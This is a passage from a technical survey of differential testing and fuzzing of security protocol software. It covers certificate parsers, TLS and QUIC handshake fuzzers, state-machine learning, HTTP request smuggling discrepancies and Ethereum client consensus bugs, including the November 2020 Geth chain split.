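The abstract gives only the comparison by number of steps, which transcert wins. But each transcert step takes about eight seconds, mostly because it has to measure coverage, while a NEZHA step takes half a second. When each ran for an hour, NEZHA found more. The original NEZHA would no longer compile, so the transcert paper used its own version, with transcert's methods of changing certificates. The result therefore suggests that outputs can guide the search better than code coverage, at least when time is short. Frankencerts, which assembles certificates at random, produced 6 vectors after 10,000 certificates and still only 6 after more than 100,000. RFCcert produced 10 vectors from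 89 certificates.

The authors traced transcert's disagreements to 17 root causes, 11 of which they believe had not been reported before. Six involve revocation lists, a CA's signed lists of the certificates it has withdrawn. One test list gave a certificate a revocation date in the future. OpenSSL and GnuTLS treated the certificate as revoked, while Mbed TLS and NSS ignored the entry and accepted it. The authors call this a false acceptance but say that no RFC has an explicit rule for this case. In *RAT* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested the parsers that read these lists.

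Another disagreement exposed a flaw in the specification. The researchers took a valid chain and deleted the issuer's name from one certificate and the matching name from the certificate above it. OpenSSL 1.1.1c treated the two empty names as a match and accepted the chain, while the other four libraries rejected it. RFC 5280 describes the main goal of validation as confirming that a name belongs to a key, but it uses inconsistent terms for the name. The researchers reported this to the IETF working group, which agreed that the wording was misleading.

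Transcert's certificates covered only 120 of the 459 rules. The largest group of missed rules, 165, was missed because the starting certificates lacked the necessary fields or values. For instance, none had name constraints, so transcert could not test a check that three libraries had lacked in 2014. Another 91 rules could not be tested because the experiments used certificates stored in files instead of live connections.

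### Learning the hostname check

These generators vary the certificate but do little to test the hostname check. The result of that check depends on both the certificate and the name the client expects, so testing it needs a different approach. A certificate for `*.example.com` should match `foo.example.com` but not `bar.foo.example.com`, and IP addresses and names in non-Latin scripts have special rules. *HVLearn* (Sivakorn, Argyros and colleagues, 2017) inferred a model of each library's behaviour and compared the models.

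For a fixed certificate, a finite automaton can represent the set of names that a library accepts. The automaton reads a name one character at a time, moves between a limited number of states, and ends in a state that means either accept or reject. HVLearn tests many names on the library, builds an automaton that fits the results, and then looks for a name on which the automaton and the library differ. If it finds one, it corrects the automaton and searches again.

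The number of names to try grows very quickly with the number of different characters allowed, so the researchers used only 13 characters. These included one lowercase letter to stand for most of the others, a digit, the wildcard `*`, a Chinese character and the null character. They made 23 certificates, each to test a particular rule or unclear passage in the RFCs.

Once two libraries each have an automaton, a program can list the ways their answers differ, whereas a fuzzer would find only some of them, by luck. Sivakorn and colleagues found an average of 121 differences between each pair of the eight programs they tested. They also checked each automaton against rules from the RFCs and found eight kinds of violation. Each rule they checked was broken by at least one program, and the average program broke three. Some programs confused IP addresses with domain names or mishandled wildcards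 in international names. Several of the violations let an attacker impersonate a site.

The automata are only approximations, because no finite number of queries can prove that one matches an implementation completely. But the researchers could confirm any difference by testing the name that revealed it on both implementations. The comparison would miss a bug shared by all the implementations unless the researchers had written a rule for that case. They also proposed combining the automata into a new specification for unclear cases, which would accept only the names that every implementation accepts. A vulnerability in that specification would have to exist in every implementation, which they considered unlikely because different people audit each one.

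### Certificates found in the wild

Most of the faults from 2014 needed artificial certificates to expose them, but parsers also disagree about real ones. Barenghi, Mainardi and Pelosi (2018), in *Systematic Parsing of X.509*, wrote a formal grammar for certificates, generated a parser from it and ran it on 11 million certificates from public web servers. The parser rejected 21.5% of them for breaking the format's rules. Seven widely used TLS libraries each accepted between 631,000 and 1,156,000 of the malformed certificates. The researchers used one such flaw to impersonate a site to OpenSSL and BoringSSL. BoringSSL grew out of OpenSSL's code, so comparing only those two would have shown agreement.

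Instead of generating certificates, Tatschner, Peters and colleagues (2024) used real ones in *ParsEval*. They ran the parsers of six libraries, in versions from 2023 and 2024, on 186,576,846 unmodified certificates from a commercial scan of the internet in July 2023. They did not check chains, dates or hostnames, so "accept" in their results means only that the library could parse the certificate.

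Mbed TLS and wolfSSL each failed to read about 13% of the certificates. The other four libraries each failed on at most 0.03%, and OpenSSL on only 0.003%. In the category that contained nearly all of their failures, Mbed TLS and wolfSSL rejected about 98% of the same certificates. The authors conclude that both parsers are incomplete and suspect that the two libraries share code or design decisions.

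OpenSSL's parser seems to check only the binary format, so its low failure rate does not make it the most correct. OpenSSL and GnuTLS parsed all 160 certificates with an invalid version number without error, while the other four libraries rejected them all. An application that relies on the parser to catch such errors would be protected by only some of the libraries. Tatschner and colleagues leave open how much these differences affect security in practice.

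Whether a library accepts a certificate can also depend on how the library was compiled. wolfSSL 5.5.4 rejected all 17 certificates with invalid parameters for one type of signature. Version 5.7.0 also rejected all 17 when built with the default settings, but only three when built with every optional feature switched on.

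## Protocol fuzzing and the TLS handshake

A certificate is a single block of data, so a tester can prepare it in advance and give every library the same bytes. A handshake is harder to test because it is an exchange. The client's second message depends on the server's first, and most later messages are encrypted.

### How protocol fuzzers produce inputs

The simplest fuzzers take a recorded message and flip bits, or insert and delete bytes, without any description of the protocol. They need little preparation and are good at finding parsers that read or write past the end of their memory. But a TLS message consists of nested parts with their own length fields, so deleting one byte makes the length of every part that contained it wrong. Many protocols also add a checksum computed from the message's contents, and the receiver discards a message whose checksum doesn't match.

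A fuzzer can recompute a checksum, but TLS protects each encrypted message with a code that the fuzzer can't compute without the secret key. *DY Fuzzing* (Ammann, Hirschi and Kremer, 2023) points out that this applies to almost every message in TLS 1.3, so a random change to the encrypted bytes has a negligible chance of producing another valid message. Switching encryption off for the test would hide any fault in how the program uses its keys.

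A grammar-based fuzzer works from a description of each message's fields, their types and how they nest. It changes a field and then corrects the lengths and checksums so that the receiver parses the message and acts on it. *SemFuzz* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps when a language model designs the tests. When the model edited the bytes of TLS messages directly, 6% of the results were well-formed enough to send, compared with 79% when it named the fields to change and an ordinary program made the edits.

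A grammar can also supply messages that never appear in recordings. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, runs on QUIC, a transport protocol with TLS built in. Both divide their data into typed units called frames. *Q3Fuzz* (Jafarov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) recorded the traffic between Firefox and 14 HTTP/3 servers. The specifications define 21 types of QUIC frame and nine types of HTTP/3 frame, but the recordings contained only four of each, so the fuzzer built new frames as well as changing recorded ones. It edited the frames before encrypting them with the keys of its own connection, so the server could read them. But writing the grammar and the client takes work, and a grammar that is too strict will never produce the malformed messages that expose a missing check.

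Coverage feedback, which mucert used for certificates, helps a fuzzer choose among inputs, however it generates them. If a changed message exercises new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it again. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), one of the best-known fuzzers, combines this with byte mutation. This combination can get past a series of simple checks, but it can't guess a key. Coverage feedback also requires access to the running code, which is often impractical for closed-source software such as Windows. And coverage doesn't record everything that matters about a handshake, since a server can run the same lines before and after authenticating the other side. Ammann and colleagues found that their fuzzer covered about as much code as other protocol fuzzers, though often different code, and concluded that coverage was a poor guide to whether a fuzzer could find attacks.

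Many fuzzing setups send one batch of messages and stop, so they never test what happens after the server's first reply. Stateful fuzzers send whole sequences of messages. Jafarov and colleagues worked out a rough state machine for each server, then used it to bring the server to a chosen state before sending the test message. They also varied when they sent messages. One crash in the Proxygen server occurred only if a malformed QUIC frame arrived while the server was still sending a page, so a fuzzer that waited after each message would have missed it.

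Sequences are difficult to fuzz because there are so many of them. Twenty message types allow 3.2 million sequences of five, even before the fuzzer changes any contents. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Identifying Logical Vulnerabilities in QUIC Implementations* (2026), reduced the number by splitting the work into three stages. Their fuzzer, MerCuriuzz, changes the contents of a frame within the RFC's limits, expands the frame into a sequence by a fixed rule, and then drops, delays or reorders some of the frames. With only the first stage, it found seven of the 14 flaws that the full version found.

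### Flaws that do not cause a crash

However a fuzzer makes its inputs, it needs a signal that a test has exposed a fault. After each test, Jafarov and colleagues' Q3Fuzz tried to open a normal connection, and repeated failures meant that the server had crashed or stopped responding. This check revealed 17 flaws, 15 of them previously unknown, in seven of the 14 servers. Twelve let a client crash the server, and the other five let a client use up its memory, disk space or processor time.

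The same study also found an error that this signal could not detect. An HTTP/3 client sends its connection options in a SETTINGS frame, and the specification requires the server to close the connection if a second one arrives. Proxygen did so, but quic-go, a server written in Go, acknowledged the second frame and carried on. Both servers would pass a test for whether they were still running. The researchers saw the violation only when they compared the two servers' state machines.

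Ammann and colleagues note that when a message sequence lets a client in without authentication, an ordinary fuzzer would drop the test as uninteresting because no memory error occurs.

Wang and colleagues measured how many flaws a crash detector misses. They took 16 QUIC implementations and ran them in pairs, sending both members of a pair the same sequence. MerCuriuzz compared whether each server closed the connection, which control frames it sent and how many, which packets it acknowledged, and what page it returned. It ignored frames that do not affect the state of the connection. A second detector compared each server's use of memory, processor time and network handles with that server's own normal level. The researchers tested 112 pairs for 24 hours each. (Sixteen implementations would give 120 pairs, but one supported only an older draft of QUIC that just seven others shared.)

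They found 14 new flaws. The resource detector alone caught nine, and the comparison alone caught eight. When they replaced both with a standard fuzzing library's default detectors, only the three flaws that crashed a server outright were easy to detect.

One of the less noticeable flaws was in the example server of quiche, Cloudflare's QUIC library. The server looped through its list of clients to send them data. When it had nothing left to send to one client, it exited the loop instead of moving on, so every client further down the list got no data. Processor and memory use looked normal.

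Three implementations, aioquic, picoquic and xquic, stored out-of-order handshake data without any limit, until memory ran out. The QUIC specification requires a server to be able to hold at least 4,096 bytes of such data but gives no maximum. The problem showed up in the memory measurements but not in the comparison of replies, because storing too much data barely changes what a server sends.

Most of the raw differences were not flaws. In a 24-hour run on aioquic, 99,411 tests produced 92 distinct reports, of which 16 remained after the researchers replayed the traffic. Eight of those were duplicates and three were false alarms, which left five flaws. Some false alarms in the study came from servers stricter than the RFC requires. For example, one server closed the connection when it received a type of frame that the others accepted.

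SemFuzz tests an implementation against the specification instead of against a second implementation. A language model extracts rules from the RFC, each with a requirement for the sender and the response that the receiver should give. Each test deliberately breaks one rule. For instance, TLS 1.3 lets a client offer a key from an earlier session in an extension called pre_shared_key, which must come last in the ClientHello. The TLS library in Windows did not check the position and completed the handshake with the extension out of place. This could lead to a crash, but only after a long series of further exchanges, so a fuzzer that detects only immediate crashes would have missed the bug.

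Sun and colleagues tested seven implementations of four protocols and got 16 alarms. Developers confirmed ten of them as real flaws, five of which were new. The best of four other fuzzers found five flaws in the same programs. All ten confirmed flaws were in Windows components, while the three alarms for OpenSSL were false. Like RFCcert, this approach can catch a mistake that every implementation shares, but it depends on extracting the RFC's rules correctly. The model found 84% of the 1,721 rules in a list compiled by hand, and 23% of the rules it produced were wrong.

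### Comparing replies to the first message

In *Exploiting Dissent* (2017), Walz and Sikora avoided the problems of encryption and message order by testing only the ClientHello. This first message is unencrypted, so a tester can send the same bytes to every server.

Their generator starts from one real ClientHello and represents it as a tree. Each leaf is a simple field, such as a version number, and each branch is a part that contains others, such as the list of extensions. The generator then repeats three steps:

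1. It picks an operation and a suitable place in the tree at random. It may delete, duplicate or shorten a part, change a number, insert random bytes, or build a new part that follows the grammar.
2. It usually repairs some of the lengths around the change. Half of these repairs are complete, and the other half skip each level of the tree with a probability of one half, which leaves some lengths wrong.
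3. It stops with a probability of one half, and otherwise returns to the first step.

Half of the messages get only one round of changes, and the average is two. The changed messages break only a few rules each, so a server is likely to read most of a message before it reaches the fault.

Servers that behave identically still send different bytes, because each ServerHello contains fresh random values. Walz and Sikora therefore reduced each reply to a label, in two ways. The coarse version recorded only whether the server sent a ServerHello within a tenth of a second. The finer one also recorded the type of any alert. The labels from all the servers for one input formed an outcome vector, and they counted the distinct vectors that contained a disagreement. With five servers and two labels, the coarse version allows at most 2⁵ − 2 = 30 such vectors.

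The servers were OpenSSL, BoringSSL, wolfSSL, Mbed TLS and MatrixSSL. Walz and Sikora compared their generator with AFL, with NEZHA and with TLS-Attacker, a tool that builds and alters TLS messages. Each method produced 100 sets of 100,000 messages. On average, their generator found 17% more distinct disagreements than the next best method under the coarse labels, and 76% more under the finer ones. The differences in coverage, which they measured in the parts of MatrixSSL that read TLS messages, were much smaller:

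| Generator | Lines covered |
|---|---|
| Walz and Sikora | 26.6% |
| AFL | 25.7% |
| NEZHA | 24.0% |
| TLS-Attacker | 21.9% |

All the coverage figures are low because most of the uncovered lines handle messages other than the ClientHello. As with mucert, differences in coverage explain little of the difference in how many disagreements were found.

NEZHA did worse than AFL here, although it had done better in its developers' own tests on certificates. Walz and Sikora suspect this is because they gave it only one starting message, while the certificate tests began with 1,000. Their generator's lead may shrink in longer runs. It does not learn from the servers' replies, so it will eventually stop finding new disagreements, while AFL and NEZHA keep adjusting to what they find.

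The disagreements led to 16 separate issues. The most serious was in MatrixSSL, which ignored two length fields when it read a ClientHello and assumed that the extensions continued to the end of the received data. But it used the stated length when it recorded the message for the final integrity check. Someone on the network could therefore add extensions that the server would process without either side detecting the change. Walz and Sikora saw no obvious way to exploit this with the extensions that MatrixSSL supported. wolfSSL treated surplus data as the start of the next message, which broke the specification but did not seem to affect security.

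Three of the five servers also mishandled compression negotiation. A client lists the compression methods it supports, and the server must choose from that list. MatrixSSL, wolfSSL and Mbed TLS all chose "no compression" even when the client had not offered it.

Walz and Sikora blame some of the issues on the TLS specification of the time, which often defined what senders should do but not how receivers should respond to violations. Each developer therefore had to decide how strict to be.

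### Learning a state machine from each server

Testing whether a server enforces the order of the handshake requires sending more than one message. De Ruiter and Poll did this in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations* (2015) by learning a state machine for each TLS library, using only the messages it sent and received. HVLearn later took a similar approach to hostname checks.

The learner works with the names of messages, such as "ClientHello" or "Finished". A test harness turns each name into real bytes, using the keys and random values of the current connection, and turns the server's reply back into a name. The learning goes in a loop:

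1. The learner sends a sequence of messages, notes the reply to each and resets the server.
2. It assumes that two sequences lead to the same state if the server has given the same replies to whatever came next.
3. It builds a state machine that fits all the replies so far.
4. It tries further sequences and compares the replies with those that the state machine predicts. If one differs, it corrects the state machine and continues. If none differs up to a set length, it stops.

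De Ruiter and Poll tested TLS 1.2 and older versions, in which the client normally sends ClientKeyExchange and ChangeCipherSpec between its ClientHello and its Finished. ClientKeyExchange contributes to the shared secret, and ChangeCipherSpec signals that the sender will encrypt everything from then on. The simplified example below shows what a learner would record for two servers that differ in a single reply.

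| Sent so far | Reply to ClientKeyExchange | Reply to ChangeCipherSpec | Reply to Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClientHello | none | alert | alert |
| ClientHello, ClientKeyExchange | alert | none | Server A: alert. Server B: completes the handshake |
| ClientHello, ClientKeyExchange, ChangeCipherSpec | alert | alert | completes the handshake |

Each row has a different set of replies, so the learner treats the rows as three different states. Server A has one route to a completed handshake, which passes through all three. Server B has an extra transition from the second state straight to the end, so a client can complete the handshake without switching on encryption. Server B does not crash, and a fuzzer that tests only correctly ordered handshakes would never find this transition.

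Java's TLS library, JSSE, had this flaw. After such a handshake, its server encrypted the data it sent but accepted unencrypted data from the client, which anyone on the network could read or change. In a worse version of the flaw, JSSE's client accepted a Finished message at any point after the ServerHello, even if the server had not yet proved its identity. Oracle fixed the problem in January 2015.

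De Ruiter and Poll analysed nine implementations, some in several versions, and found new security flaws in JSSE, GnuTLS and OpenSSL. GnuTLS erased its record of the handshake if it received a heartbeat, a message meant to keep a connection alive, so the final check no longer covered the earlier messages. The flaw appeared as extra states in the state machine, which shrank from 12 states to seven in a later, fixed version. OpenSSL accepted an extra ChangeCipherSpec after the handshake and then used the same keys in both directions.

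Every implementation produced a different state machine, so a simple comparison would have reported a disagreement for every pair. Many of the differences were in error messages, which the specification leaves largely to the developer. One library answered ChangeCipherSpec immediately, while the others waited for Finished, and the specification was not clear enough to rule this out. De Ruiter and Poll therefore inspected each diagram by eye for surplus states and extra paths to exchanging data. The simplest state machine had six states, and they suggested using it as a reference for checking the others automatically.

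Learning took from a few minutes to more than eight hours per server. The search has a maximum length, so it would miss a backdoor that opens after the same message arrives 100 times. It also treats each message as a fixed unit, so it can't find mistakes in how a server parses one. De Ruiter and Poll say it would not have found Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that let attackers read the memory of OpenSSL servers.

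These tests all ran on the researchers' own machines. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to servers on the public internet, which include commercial products and unusual configurations that a laboratory would miss. A remote server may reply late, or may be several machines running different software, so the same sequence can get different replies. When replies differed, the learner repeated the sequence seven times and kept the most common result.

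The learner also had to avoid overloading other people's servers. It stored earlier replies and skipped sequences that could no longer change anything, such as those that continued after the server had closed the connection. In a test on OpenSSL, skipping these sequences cut the number of connections in the first round of learning from 140,707 to 2,447.

Maehren and colleagues started with 7,337 domains whose owners invite security testing, and obtained state machines for 1,304. Most of the other domains either did not support TLS on the usual port or exceeded the time limit. The state machines had up to 39 states each and were far too numerous to inspect by eye, so a program marked every route that the RFCs allow and reported any transition that left these routes without causing an error, or that led back to them.

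The program found 11 domains that accepted two ClientHello messages in one handshake. Both messages influenced the settings of the connection, but the servers left the first out of the record that the Finished message protects, so an attacker on the network could have changed the settings without the client noticing. The researchers traced the flaw to Citrix NetScaler, a commercial product. Two other domains reacted differently to two kinds of damaged message, a difference that can gradually reveal encrypted data. Harmless departures from the rules were far more common. For example, 465 domains ignored messages they should have rejected. The share of serious flaws on the internet as a whole may be higher, because sites that pay for bug reports have usually had more testing than most.

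### Comparing handshakes as symbolic steps

State machine learning varies the order of messages but not their contents, while Walz and Sikora's method varies the contents of only the first message. An attacker can vary both order and contents, for example by taking a certificate from one connection, signing a new handshake with a different key and sending the result at an unexpected moment. To compare how two servers respond to such an attack, a tester has to continue the handshake past the point where encryption begins.

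Comparing bytes doesn't work for the TLS handshake. If a tester sends the same ClientHello to two correct servers, each picks its own random value and its own half of the key exchange, so their ServerHello messages differ. The two connections then have different keys, so the encrypted data that follows differs too, even though both servers are behaving the same way. The tester can't reuse the inputs either. A Finished message depends on the keys and earlier messages of its connection, so the second server will reject one computed for the first.

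The solution comes from a model that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao devised in the 1980s for analysing protocol designs. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the network and can intercept, alter, replay and create messages, but can't break the cryptography. The model describes messages as terms, which are expressions that show how someone built a message without giving its actual bytes. If senc(*m*, *k*) stands for message *m* encrypted with key *k*, and sdec for decryption, then the rule

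sdec(senc(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m*

means that anyone with the key can recover the message. The attacker has no other way to get *m* out of the encrypted term.

Ammann and colleagues built a fuzzer on this model. Its test cases are lists of symbolic steps, which it mutates instead of the bytes. One step might be "send senc(Finished, *k*), where *k* is the key derived from the server's reply". When the fuzzer runs the test, it reads the reply, computes the real key and produces the right bytes for that connection. It can run more than 700 tests a second on each processor core.

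The fuzzer found seven vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, LibreSSL and wolfSSL, including four new ones in wolfSSL. Three other protocol fuzzers and a test suite found none of the seven. The 2023 version could detect a flaw that did not corrupt memory only if the flaw broke a security property on a list it was given. One such property is that a client and server that both finish a handshake must agree on its settings. Someone has to write each property precisely and often add code to every library to report the values involved.

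Gouville, Hirschi and Kremer (2026), in *DDYF*, replaced much of this list with a comparison between implementations. Their fuzzer runs the same symbolic steps on several libraries and uses the Dolev-Yao model to interpret the differences. In the earlier example, both correct servers reply with a ServerHello containing a fresh random value and a fresh key share, followed by messages encrypted with the resulting key. The replies have the same symbolic description, so the differing bytes no longer matter. If one server answers a wrongly signed message with an alert and the other continues the handshake, the descriptions differ, and the tester has a discrepancy worth investigating.

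Gouville and colleagues tested four TLS implementations (OpenSSL, BoringSSL, wolfSSL and LibreSSL) and two implementations (libssh and wolfSSH) of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. They found numerous new RFC violations across all six, and say a fuzzer that doesn't compare implementations could hardly have detected them. Their method also caught vulnerabilities that other fuzzers miss, some because they require the abilities of a Dolev-Yao attacker and others because detecting them would otherwise require a complicated security property.

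Adding a library to the original fuzzer takes hundreds of lines of code, and adding a protocol takes thousands. Lenaerts (2026), in *Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS*, connected the fuzzer to one more TLS library. The symbolic approach also misses attacks that depend on changes too small for its terms to express, so byte-level fuzzers are still useful for testing parsers.

Symbolic comparison removes differences caused by random values and keys, but it doesn't make the libraries more independent. LibreSSL and BoringSSL are both forks of OpenSSL, so wolfSSL is the only one of the four TLS implementations with a separate origin.

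## Systems in which the disagreement is itself the flaw

So far, a disagreement between two implementations has been a clue that one of them probably had a bug, which endangered its own users whatever the other implementation did. Some systems, however, give the same data to two implementations and work only if both treat it alike. A disagreement then does harm even if the specification allows both readings. Proxies and web servers depend on each other in this way, as do the programs that run the Ethereum blockchain. Libraries that read JWT and SAML login tokens can cause similar trouble within one application.

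### Where one web request ends

A browser's request often passes through a proxy, which filters, caches or distributes requests, before it reaches the origin server that produces the page. The proxy and the origin server still most often communicate over HTTP/1.1, a version of the web's protocol. To save time, the proxy may send requests from many users over one connection, one directly after another. HTTP/1.1 has no labels that link a response to its request, so the proxy matches them by order.

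Both machines therefore have to agree on where each request ends. *HTTP/1.1* offers two ways to mark the end, and this causes most of the attacks described below, according to *HTTP request smuggling*, a guide from the web security company PortSwigger. The Content-Length header can give the body's length in bytes. Alternatively, the sender can split the body into chunks, write the length before each one, and finish with a chunk of length 0.

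*The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2024) reports a fault in how the LiteSpeed web server read Content-Length. The field is a decimal number, but LiteSpeed read any value that began with 0 as octal, or base 8. Suppose an attacker sends `Content-Length: 0100` and a body of 100 bytes through a proxy to LiteSpeed. The proxy reads the length as 100, and LiteSpeed reads it as 64.

| Bytes on the shared connection | Proxy's reading | LiteSpeed's reading |
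|---|---|---|
| Headers of the attacker's request | Start of request 1 | Start of request 1 |
| First 64 bytes of the body | Body of request 1 | Body of request 1 |
| Last 36 bytes of the body | Body of request 1 | Request 2 |
| Another user's request | Request 2 | Request 3 |

The attacker can use the last 36 bytes to write a short request for a page that the proxy is supposed to block. The proxy treats those bytes as data, so it doesn't apply its access rules to the request. This attack is called request smuggling. The server also sends three responses where the proxy expects two, so another user may receive the wrong one. Miggo's *CVE-2025-43859*, an advisory on the Python library h11, describes a variant in which the server reads the next user's request, including the session key, as part of the attacker's. This variant requires flaws in both h11 and the proxy, so fixing either one prevents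 it.

LiteSpeed violated the specification here, but the proxies did not, because the specification lets a proxy forward leading zeros unchanged. At least seven did so, including Squid and Varnish. HAProxy also complied, but its maintainer made it remove the zeros after the researchers explained that this would protect LiteSpeed servers behind it.

Often the specification doesn't settle the matter. Kallus and colleagues note that HTTP/1.1 has a formal grammar for what senders may produce, but in most cases lets receivers interpret malformed messages as they like. PortSwigger's *HTTP Desync Attacks* lists several odd ways of reading a header and notes that each is harmless unless only one of the front and back servers has it, in which case it is a major threat.

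### The HTTP Garden

Kallus and colleagues assembled 32 origin servers, 12 proxies and seven cloud services, and built a fuzzer to find messages that the origin servers parsed differently. An earlier tool, T-Reqs, examined only what proxies forwarded and sent one request at a time, so it could not detect faults in origin servers or faults that require several requests on one connection.

The HTTP Garden's test inputs are streams, each a list of byte strings to send over a single connection. The fuzzer changes bytes within a string, adds, removes or joins strings, or replaces a grammatical part such as the request method. It then proceeds as follows:

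1. It sends the first string to every origin server, collects output until a timeout, and continues with the next string.
2. Each origin server returns its own reading of the request: the address, headers, body and protocol version.
3. If the readings differ, the fuzzer checks whether the difference is "meaningful", that is, more than a permitted difference. A script has already recorded each server's permitted quirks, such as support for the obsolete HTTP/0.9.
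4. It then checks whether the difference is "durable". At least one proxy in the collection must forward the input in a form on which the origin servers still disagree.

To see what a proxy changes, the researchers point it at an echo server, which returns the exact bytes it receives. The fuzzer measures coverage on some of the servers and favours streams that produce a new combination of code paths. It never mutates a stream that has already caused a disagreement, because this would mostly produce more examples of the same bug.

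The first filter is somewhat risky because permitted behaviour can form half of an attack, as HAProxy's leading zeros did. The second is closer to what matters for security, but its result depends on which proxies are in the collection.

The study found 122 distinct discrepancies. Developers had fixed 68 of them by publication, and the researchers classed 39 as exploitable. One group came from Python's standard function for reading integers, which has ignored underscores between digits since version 3.6. Apache Traffic Server, a proxy, read the chunk length `0_ff` as 0 and forwarded it unchanged. The Python servers AIOHTTP, Gunicorn and Tornado, which all used that function, read it as 255.

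Another attack relied on line endings. A line in HTTP normally ends with a carriage return (CR) and a line feed (LF), but Node.js accepted a CR followed by any other character at the end of a chunk line, and three proxies forwarded such lines. The first fixes by Google and Akamai, which run two of those proxies, blocked the original attack message but not close variants. ecosyste.ms' *The HTTP Garden*, a copy of the project's bug list, records later fixes from both companies.

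Using the same software at both ends does not fully prevent request smuggling. OpenBSD's proxy, relayd, could alter the Content-Length value after checking it, which let an attacker smuggle requests to any server behind it, even another copy of relayd.

Kallus and colleagues left open whether malformed responses could cause similar problems. In *The Silent Danger in HTTP* (2025), Mu, Chen and colleagues investigated this with a fuzzer that compares how 19 implementations handle responses as well as requests.

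### Differences that maintainers declined to fix

The clearest refusal came from nginx, a widely used web server that accepts a lone LF at the end of a chunk line. The specification permits this in headers but not in chunks, and the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2023) records that the difference was intentional. Only header parsers have to remain compatible with HTTP/1.0.

Kallus (2024), in *[PATCH] Enforce that CR precede LF in chunk lines*, sent nginx's developers a change that would make it reject chunk lines in which no CR precedes the LF. He conceded that the problem was probably minor. It only let an attacker who had to guess a message's length be off by one and still succeed. Apache and Node.js already rejected these lines, so he expected the change to break almost no clients.

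Dounin (2024), replying under the same title, declined the change. An older version of the specification had advised servers to tolerate any deviation they could interpret unambiguously. Newer versions say that a server "should" reject it, and Dounin argued that accepting it was therefore still not a violation. He saw little or no benefit in the change and thought it would complicate testing, especially with requests typed by hand.

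HAProxy's developers received a report about the same leniency on the day Kallus wrote to nginx, and fixed it within five days. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) lists it as a vulnerability in Go's own web library, because it could allow smuggling in combination with another server that mishandles a lone LF. Kallus and colleagues had known of no such server but had warned that somebody might write one. Dounin could reasonably call the risk small in early 2024, but it depends on proxies that nginx's developers don't control.

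Microsoft's Azure content network treated the header value `,chunked` as "chunked" but forwarded it with the comma, and three origin servers interpreted the forwarded value as a different, unknown encoding. Azure's behaviour had changed by the end of November 2023, but two weeks later Microsoft closed the case on the grounds that it did not consider HTTP smuggling a vulnerability. It has since changed its position at least in part, issuing a security advisory in 2025 for request smuggling in its ASP.NET Core framework. *The HTTP Garden*, Narf Industries' page for the project, names several smaller projects that ignored reports.

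Since an attack usually needs two programs, each developer can blame the other. Kallus and colleagues hold every party responsible for following the standard strictly. PortSwigger's *HTTP/1.1 must die* argues that fixing implementations one at a time will never end the problem, and that websites should move to HTTP/2. Kallus and colleagues agree that HTTP/2 or HTTP/3 would remove many of these flaws, but only if every connection between the browser and the origin server used it.

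### Ethereum clients must compute the same result

Ethereum is a public ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain by running programs called clients. Users submit transactions, which transfer the currency ETH or run smart contracts, small programs stored on the ledger. Nodes group transactions into blocks, and every node executes them to compute the new blockchain state, which consists of every account's balance and stored data. If one client computes a different state, the nodes running it reject blocks that others accept, and the chain splits in two.

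Blockchain nodes only have to agree on the state. They also keep pools of transactions waiting for a block, and *Towards Automated Discovery of Asymmetric Mempool DoS in Blockchains* (2023) notes that differences between these pools do not make the network insecure. A tester therefore still has to know which outputs must be identical, but any difference in those outputs is a flaw.

Bugs that cause a split are rare. Before 2020, developers and researchers found 13 in the two most popular clients, Geth and OpenEthereum. Most fuzzers looked for them by setting up a blockchain state and running a single transaction. Yang, Kim and Chun, in *Finding Consensus Bugs in Ethereum via Multi-transaction Differential Fuzzing* (2021), argued that this leaves some client states untested, because a client's variables hold more than the official state. An account with no ETH may be an ordinary account with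 a balance of 0, or a deleted one whose variable still contains 3. A test that starts from the official state can produce only the first.

The fuzzer Fluffy generates sequences of transactions by changing saved sequences, for instance by copying a transaction or editing a contract's code. It runs each new sequence on Geth and OpenEthereum and compares their states after each transaction. It stops the test if the states differ, and it saves sequences that exercise new code for further changes. Fluffy skips signature checks to save time, and it replaces random addresses with ones in use because a random 20-byte address almost never belongs to a contract.

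Fluffy ran more than 350 million transactions in 12 hours, 510 times as many as EVMLab, a fuzzer maintained by Ethereum's developers. The researchers also put 11 known bugs back into the clients, including two that Fluffy had discovered. Fluffy found ten of them within 12 hours, though three of these required special settings or an earlier version of the fuzzer.

Both of the new bugs were in Geth. One needed two transactions:

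| Step | Balance under the specification | Balance in Geth |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction 1: a contract deletes itself, then receives 2 ETH | account gone | account gone |
| Transaction 2: its old address receives 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 3 ETH |

Geth had marked the account as deleted but kept its 2 ETH in a variable, then added them to the new account at the same address. The two clients' states were still identical after the first transaction, so no single-transaction test could have exposed the bug. Version 1.9.20 fixed it, according to Geth's advisory *GHSA-xw37-57qp-9mm4*.

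The other bug was in a built-in contract that copies data. Geth returned a pointer to the original data instead of a separate copy, so if a program later overwrote the original, the returned data changed too. A contract could then store one value on Geth nodes and a different value on nodes running other clients.

### The split of November 2020

The copying bug caused a real split four months after Yang, Kim and Chun reported it. *Geth v1.9.17 Post Mortem* (karalabe, 2020) gives the Geth team's account. The bug entered Geth with version 1.9.7 in November 2019. The team received the report on 15 July 2020 and released a fix five days later without announcing it. On 11 November somebody triggered the bug, deliberately according to karalabe, and nodes still running the old versions split from the rest.

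The split was therefore between old and new versions of Geth. The fix had brought new versions back into agreement with the specification and with three other clients (Besu, Nethermind and OpenEthereum), but it put them in conflict with old ones.

Infura, a service through which many applications connect to Ethereum, was among the operators still running an old version. Those applications went down, and several exchanges suspended trading in ETH. Yang, Kim and Chun report that about 30 blocks on the abandoned chain were lost, along with transfers worth roughly $8.6 million. CoinDesk reported that operators who had skipped the update thought it was minor.

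karalabe defended the silence. Node operators can take weeks or months to update, and an announcement would have told attackers where to look in the meantime. Most nodes had updated by November, and the network as a whole survived. One commenter replied that the team could have marked a later release as critical without revealing why. The commenter also saw a contradiction in telling operators that old versions are fine, and even good for diversity, while relying on them to install secret fixes.

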